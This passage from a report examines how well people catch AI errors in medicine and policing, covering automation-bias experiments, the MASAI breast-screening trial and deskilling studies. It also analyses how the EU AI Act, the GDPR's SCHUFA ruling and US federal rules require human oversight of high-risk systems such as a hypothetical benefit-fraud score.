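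A ban would have drawbacks, however, and the known failures don't show that careful use is impossible. In Lipps's case, a request for her bank records would probably have ended the investigation before anyone arrested her. It seems reasonable to bar a department from using the software until it has rules like Detroit's and outsiders can check whether it follows them. Detroit's audit could show whether even these safeguards are enough, because it must record whether police had independent evidence for each arrest over six and a half years.

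## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

A detective who reviews a facial recognition match is supposed to catch AI errors, as was the remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus was inactive. Such cases show that people sometimes miss these errors, but not how often, because few organisations count the errors reviewers catch. Researchers can measure how often people miss them by giving participants AI output that the researchers know is wrong and seeing who follows it, which directly tests for automation bias.

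### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

In 2020 engineers at Ohio State University developed *Joint Activity Testing*, which measures how well people and a system perform together. Testing the software alone wouldn't reveal how its mistakes affect the people using it. The testers choose cases on which the system does well, moderately and badly, and look at each group separately, because an average over all the cases could hide a rare disaster.

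Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the engineers' largest test. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each rated their concern for ten patients on a scale from 0 to 10. They saw every patient's vital signs and laboratory results. For some patients, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

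Participants performed well if they showed more concern for the emergency patients than for the others. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the engineers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

A decline of more than 100% means that nurses rated emergency patients lower, on average, than stable ones. Suppose that without AI, they rate emergency patients 4 points higher on average. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% decline closes it, and a 120% decline leaves the emergency patients 0.8 points below the stable ones.

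The software did poorly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy, and its misleading predictions led nurses who used it to mistake emergencies for stable patients and the reverse. The AI's notes hardly helped, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Mike Rayo, one of the engineers, said it "swept everything else away".

Most participants were undergraduates, and no real patient depended on their ratings. The engineers are also building software to make their method easier to use, so they have an interest in showing it is needed. The experiment measured how much damage a misleading prediction does, but a hospital also needs to know how often its own system produces one. Cases of middling quality are useful because they show how inaccurate a prediction can get before nurses would do better without it.

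### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set with errors that the researchers had put into three of the six.

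Doctors given the original advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and doctors given advice that was altered in some cases scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. The 76.1% includes the unaltered cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group got about 38% of the altered cases wrong, four times the first group's error rate. Doctors still got most of the altered cases right, though some may never have opened the bad recommendation.

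The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in an earlier study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below what people achieved alone. The Pakistani trial shows that training didn't make doctors immune to bad advice, but the training may have helped, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

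The best-known earlier experiment is from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

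| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The table overstates how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone, because part of each gap comes from correct suggestions helping them.

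An AI system can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI markings. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had not marked fell from 71% without the markings to 39% with them.

All these experiments used test cases with nothing at stake, and doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which some doctors received a chatbot's report on the patient. The researchers could not distinguish those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors without a report, so they found no sign that doctors were copying the AI's assessment. This is somewhat reassuring, but the trial wasn't designed to test how doctors respond to a wrong report, and the notes would also have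 been indistinguishable if doctors had ignored the reports.

### Why people accept wrong answers

*Anchoring* is the tendency to judge later evidence in light of the first answer one sees. A nurse who has just read that a patient's risk is 5% may think of harmless reasons for a rising heart rate. This can happen even to people with no special trust in machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Reminding people that AI makes mistakes may therefore do little, because the advice still shapes how they read the evidence.

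Vigilance also falls when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The mammogram experiment had errors in 30% of its main set, far more than real systems make, so Sánchez warns against applying its figures to ordinary practice. But frequent errors give radiologists more reason to be suspicious, so in this respect real reviewers could do worse. Attention can also fade within a single session, as it did among the coding-agent users who saw repeated approval prompts.

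Lack of time probably makes people worse at catching AI errors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that when a task demands more attention than people can spare, they may accept the model's answer without checking it. *Cognitive reshaping* also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. None of the experiments above compared reviewers who had more time with reviewers who had less, so they don't show how much extra time would help. The Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, longer than many real appointments.

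Explanations of an AI's answers often raise people's trust in right and wrong answers alike. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and reviewers accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If explanations raise both rates by ten percentage points, reviewers' average performance improves because they accept 855 right answers instead of 760, but they also accept 30 wrong ones instead of 25. An explanation works as a safeguard only if it makes people more likely to reject wrong answers. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations that separate software produces after the prediction, so a convincing one may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

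### How a tool that usually helps can do net harm

Suppose a ward uses an AI warning tool for 10,000 patients. For the 9,800 stable patients, it gives good advice and halves the number of needless emergency calls. The other 200 are getting worse in an unusual way, and the tool rates them as low risk. Nurses working alone would miss 10% of these emergencies, but nurses who see the tool's rating miss 60%.

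| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Needless calls (9,800 stable patients) | 980 | 490 |
| Missed emergencies (200 patients) | 20 | 120 |
| All mistakes | 1,000 | 610 |

The tool improves the nurses' judgement for 98% of patients and cuts their mistakes by 39%. With it, they make 490 fewer needless calls but miss 100 more emergencies. The tool therefore does net harm if a missed emergency is more than 4.9 times as bad as a needless call, which it surely is.

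The result depends on which patients the tool's errors affect. If the tool gave bad advice about 200 stable patients instead, its errors would cause extra calls but no deaths. A hospital therefore has to measure how nurses perform with the tool on the dangerous cases separately, as Joint Activity Testing does, and compare that with how they perform without it.

### Whether doctors lose skill over time

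A person who follows an AI's wrong answer has not necessarily become worse at the job. To test for loss of skill, researchers have to compare how well people perform without the tool before and after they get used to it.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before their centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

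In this observational study, the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may also have changed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Doctors may also have chosen to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the rest.

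Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give more attention to the rest, which isn't necessarily harmful. They recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI off and track performance with and without it separately. Budzyń and two colleagues, replying to this and other letters, described their study as hypothesis-generating.

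A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
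|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group differed significantly from its baseline once the AI was removed.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Despite its size, their trial has a margin of error for the experienced doctors that includes a drop of about five percentage points, close to the six that the Polish study found. The doctors also judged the size of each growth by eye, so their counts are less reliable than counts of laboratory-confirmed adenomas.

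The Polish result, even if correct, doesn't show that hospitals should give up the software. In one randomised trial that Sánchez cites, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If AI raises the rate by 14.4 percentage points where doctors use it and lowers it by 6.0 where they don't, a hospital that uses AI in more than about 30% of colonoscopies finds adenomas in more patients overall than it would without AI. The real benefit may be smaller, because many observational studies have found none. Budzyń and colleagues add that doctors in the comparison groups of randomised trials may have lost some skill, which would make AI look better than it is.

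### Ways to improve human review

One way to prevent anchoring is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, a technique called *cognitive forcing*. Recording both judgements also shows whether the AI is doing harm. If a nurse first rates her concern at 8, then sees a low-risk prediction and changes her rating to 3, the hospital can later check which rating was better. After a few hundred such changes, it would know whether nurses' ratings tend to get better or worse when they revise them.

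Cognitive forcing has two drawbacks: the reviewer has to do the whole task, so the tool saves less time, and people can anchor on their own first answer. In a trial described by Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One possible explanation the researchers gave, but didn't test, is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Cognitive forcing might make that problem worse.

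Another approach is to show people evidence instead of a conclusion. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about factual claims. They could open the two documents behind each verdict, and they rated these documents the most useful information both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, so an explanation can make people less likely to check the evidence that would expose a mistake.

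The evidence does have to be easy to see. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which users opened a linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own pilot, which had no time limit, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, which helps catch errors but saves no work. Ratings of usefulness also don't prove that people made better decisions. And the AI can choose misleading evidence. When the nurses saw only the AI's notes, without a prediction, the notes still helped or misled them as predictions did, but less strongly.

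Planting known errors in the normal workload might keep reviewers alert as well as measure how many errors they catch. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of luggage and then telling screeners whether they caught them. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI outputs a day and 0.5% are wrong. Adding five planted errors a day raises the share of wrong outputs to about 5%. After 20 working days, the office would also know the reviewer's catch rate to within about six percentage points, if that rate is around 90%. The office must make sure that no planted error takes effect. No published trial seems to have tested whether this method improves the review of AI output, so an office that adopts it should check that reviewers also catch more of the real errors.

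A second reader helps most if neither reader sees the other's answer, because two people who see the same wrong prediction are likely to make the same mistake. The AI can be one of the independent readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in this study, one radiologist plus the AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists.

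Other AI models can also help check an AI's answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings from three other companies' models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Real errors would probably be harder to catch this way, because different language models often make the same mistakes on their own, whereas the other models had no particular reason to share the planted errors.

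### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows that AI support can work well when a clinic plans who checks what. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists. MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI decided how many radiologists read each mammogram.

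The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44% the trial measured.

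Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
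| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with far fewer readings and no more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, but this difference could be chance, since the true effect could range from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had set out only to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, which they did.

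Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them earlier may save lives, but some might never have caused trouble, and treating those women would only have harmed them. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

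The division of work probably explains much of the success. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, and the mammograms of the women most likely to have cancer got a second reading. The AI's output was also easy to check, because it marked a place in the image that a radiologist could look at directly, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis can mean working through the whole case again.

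MASAI's radiologists saw the AI's markings, so they may sometimes have missed a cancer that the AI left unmarked, as readers in the eye-tracking study did. But the trial counted cancers diagnosed in the following two years, including any missed for this reason. Any such missed cancers were too few to cause a noticeable overall rise in interval cancers.

Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says that getting started mostly means connecting the software to existing computer systems. But the trial tested one version of the software with one rule for sharing out the readings, and a different version can send different women to a second reader. On past Norwegian mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a region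 that updates its software should check that the cut-off for a second reader still suits the new scores.

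## What the EU AI Act requires at each point

A radiologist looked at every mammogram in the Swedish trial because the researchers designed the screening that way. European law will make human oversight compulsory for many other uses of AI. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans a few practices and sets detailed duties for *high-risk* systems. Those duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

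A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. Or its use may appear in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, policing and public benefits. A sepsis alarm would probably qualify as a medical device. Legal research software is on the list if it is made for judges but not if it is made for lawyers. Driverless cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules.

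A general-purpose chatbot can also be high-risk, depending on how its developer presents it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count it as high-risk if the developer describes it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

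### A hypothetical benefit-fraud score

Suppose a company sells a city a model that scores 100,000 benefit recipients for likely fraud. Two per cent of the recipients are committing fraud, and the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. It therefore flags 1,200 people who are committing fraud and 4,900 who are not. A caseworker looks at each flagged file and decides whether to stop that person's benefit.

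Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission includes systems that check whether recipients are entitled to what they get, which counts against any objection from the company that its model only picks files for checking. The Act's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to credit scoring.

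### Before release

Article 9 requires the developer, which the Act calls the *provider*, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it has already set. This is better than Utah's contract with Doctronic, which listed metrics without thresholds. But the provider chooses the thresholds, so it could decide that wrongly flagging 5% of honest recipients is acceptable.

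Under Article 10, the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The fraud model learns from past investigations. If the city mostly investigated single parents, its records will show plenty of fraud by single parents and little by anyone else, whatever the true rates. The developer must look for such biases and correct them. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also allowed deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if they can't find or correct the bias without it and meet strict conditions.

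Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level and the relevant accuracy measures in the instructions. The fraud model classifies 94.3% of people correctly, so the company could truthfully report 94% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. The city most needs to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who actually committed fraud, which is about 20%. The Act does not specify which measures are relevant.

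Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later training data. The Dutch benefits model had this problem, because officials' decisions on the cases it selected became new training examples.

The last step before release is a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, developers of benefit systems carry out this check themselves. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The developer verifies its own quality management, examines its technical documents, and checks its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after release. It must then sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the system, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Developers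 of remote facial recognition need an outside assessor unless they have fully applied the relevant published standards.

### When authority is granted

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The developer must also enable them to stay alert to automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

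Article 26 requires the city itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The city must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It may not use a model that the developer has not registered in the EU database.

A public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 requires the body to describe how it will use the system and how often, who may be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how to complain. The Dutch tax authority completed a data protection assessment only after it had stopped using its model, which would be too late under this rule.

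The city must send the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems and put a summary in the EU database, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny from public bodies than Article 27 does. On that reading, a country could add an approval step.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a security camera to a database, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained. Where the rule applies, it has the same weakness as Detroit's three sign-offs if both people only compare the photos.

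Article 26 also protects suspects with a rule that has no such waiver. When police search recorded footage, they may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match. Detroit's settlement goes further by also ruling out arrests based only on a match and a witness's choice from a line-up. Under the Act, police might argue that the witness's choice means they did not rely solely on the match.

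### Once people rely on the output

The fraud model must record events automatically, and the city must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months is too short for benefits cases. If the model flags someone in January and the city demands repayment in spring of the next year, logs kept for the minimum time would be gone before that person could use them in an appeal.

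The city must monitor the system and tell recipients that it uses the model on them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the national authority. Article 86 lets people who suffer significant harm from a decision ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

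*Serious incidents* include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The city must report a serious incident immediately. The developer generally has up to 15 days to report it to the authority, or less if someone died. If the model discriminated against women and caseworkers stopped their benefits, that would probably count. It is less clear whether a thousand wrongful decisions spread evenly across the population would count, because an ordinary mistake about someone's income doesn't necessarily breach fundamental rights law.

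### The dates now in force

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a chatbot |
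| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk products and their safety components |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems already in use when the duties start |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) stresses that obligations already in force continue to apply despite the delay. Data protection and anti-discrimination laws also still cover the fraud score.

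Systems already in use get more time. If the company sells a high-risk model before the duties start, the duties will not apply until the model's design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling identical copies. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A city that started using the fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years without meeting the high-risk duties. Transition periods are normal in product law, but this one rewards companies for releasing systems before the deadline, which may encourage premature deployment.

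### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. Article 6 lists four kinds of task that can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
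- preparing for an assessment.

The fraud model remains high-risk, even though its score seems to fit the last of these, since it only chooses which files caseworkers read. A system can't use the exemption if it *profiles* people, by automatically evaluating things such as their finances, reliability or behaviour, and the fraud model does this, as the Dutch model did.

Software that doesn't profile anyone is a harder case. The law firm Freshfields gives converting unstructured information into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Suppose a program copies incomes from payslips into the city's database and reads €1,150 as €11,500. A caseworker sees an income far above the limit and stops the benefit, so the program's mistake decides the case even though the program hasn't evaluated anyone.

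The Commission wants authorities to interpret the exemption narrowly. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that the exemption won't apply to part of a larger AI system whose combined output materially influences a decision. The payslip reader would therefore probably be high-risk if it fed the fraud model, but might be exempt if the city used it alone.

Simple calculations fall outside the Act altogether. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, wouldn't have counted as AI, because its software inferred nothing.

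### Developers that assess themselves

The developer decides whether its system is high-risk and whether it is exempt. For most Annex III uses, it also decides whether the system complies. A developer that claims the exemption must register the system and document its reasons, which authorities can ask to see.

An honest self-assessment can still mislead, as it did with Epic's sepsis alarm, because Epic had tested the alarm against its own definition of sepsis. A company that repeated its own test during a conformity assessment would probably get the same overly favorable result.

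Companies must also recognise their risks before they can manage them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 do not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. This is weak evidence about compliance with the Act, because companies may manage risks they don't disclose, and many of these companies probably sell no high-risk AI. More worryingly, companies in the roles that experts judged most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

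There is still a case for self-assessment. Outside review of every system would delay useful ones, and the EU is already behind in setting up the bodies that would do it. An outside reviewer working from the developer's documents could also miss a fault that appears only in the city's own data. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so developers have a strong reason to be careful if authorities check enough of their assessments.

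### Effective oversight without a success rate

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how many errors the overseers must catch. The city could therefore describe its oversight as effective whether its caseworkers reject 95% of the 4,900 false flags or 60%. In the first case 245 people would wrongly lose their benefits, and in the second 1,960 would.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess human oversight. An inspector can check that caseworkers attended a course and that the screen has a stop button, but neither check shows how many false flags the caseworkers reject.

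The wording on automation bias is particularly weak, because being aware of the tendency doesn't necessarily prevent it. In the Pakistani trial described earlier, doctors with 20 hours of training in evaluating AI output still did worse when some of the advice was wrong.

An authority could require each deployer to measure the share of errors its reviewers catch and to justify that figure. A single required rate for every system would make little sense, because a missed error does far more harm in some uses than in others. The Commission could ask for this measurement and justification in the guidelines it still has to issue on applying Articles 14 and 26.

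### The SCHUFA ruling

Until the high-risk duties start, one of the main legal limits on the fraud score is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation might hope to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign each decision.

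The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

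The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the borrower couldn't get a proper explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her.

The ruling suggests a way to test the city's use of the fraud score. About 80% of the model's flags are false, so careful caseworkers would dismiss roughly that share. If they instead stop benefits in 90% of flagged cases, the score is in effect making the decision. The city would then need a legal basis for automated decisions, normally a law with safeguards such as the right to have a person reconsider the case.

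A court might not go this far. SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, whereas the city itself uses the score. A flag that leads only to a quick check may also affect the recipient too little to count, though one that delays her payments for months, as happened to some Dutch applicants, probably would count.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

The SCHUFA ruling deals with people who merely follow a score. Ben Green, a US researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that people can check an algorithm's output even when they try. His 2021 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world, many of which let a government use an algorithm if a person oversees it. But the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, so requiring oversight makes a faulty system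 look acceptable without making it safe. It also lets the agency and the company that sold the system blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

The fraud score shows how this could happen. No city council would knowingly let a program stop benefits by itself if four out of five of its flags were wrong. But a council might approve the same program if caseworkers reviewed each flag, even though nobody had measured how many false flags they would reject. If a caseworker then accepts a false flag and an innocent mother loses her benefit, the city can blame the caseworker.

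Green proposes relying mainly on *institutional oversight*. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could adopt the algorithm only if the public then reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process.

The best defence of the AI Act is that it doesn't rely on human oversight alone. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the developer has met the other requirements, such as those on testing and data. Human review can also work well, as the Swedish trial showed, and it can catch problems that a general approval would miss. For example, a caseworker may know that a claimant's odd-looking income was a one-off payment after a death in the family.

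Democratic approval has its own weakness, because voters and politicians may support harsh treatment of people they suspect of cheating, as the elected government that ran Robodebt did.

This reply is stronger against Green's broader claim than against the demand for evidence. The Act requires a city to describe its human oversight before using the fraud score, but not to show that the oversight works. The city could test that oversight on files whose correct outcome it already knows, without holding a public vote on every piece of software.

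### US rules for federal agencies

The US has no general federal law like the AI Act, but the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. These rules cover *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety, according to the National Law Review.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists the minimum practices, which include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes and a way to appeal. The deadline for agencies to adopt them or stop using the system was 3 April 2026, 20 months before the EU's first high-risk duties start. But the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025)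 covers only agencies' own use of AI and gives the public no enforceable rights.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked the lists of AI uses that they publish. The results soon after the deadline were mixed:

| Agency | What it said or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
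| Labor | Said that its one high-impact use complied |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring as unfinished and had no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one use, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for another |
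| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no updated list |

The rules seem to have led some agencies to withdraw systems, which is progress. But a completed entry shows only that an agency filled it in, and FedScoop did not test the systems. It is also hard for outsiders to judge whether a reclassification was justified. The Energy Department's two uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which may well not be high-impact. Still, the agency that has to follow the rules also decides whether they apply, much as developers do under the AI Act.

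Agencies can also waive a requirement if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Few had done so by April, but Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common. The missing update from Homeland Security is probably the most serious gap. Its agents use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people and check their faces against a database, and a false match could lead them to detain the wrong person.
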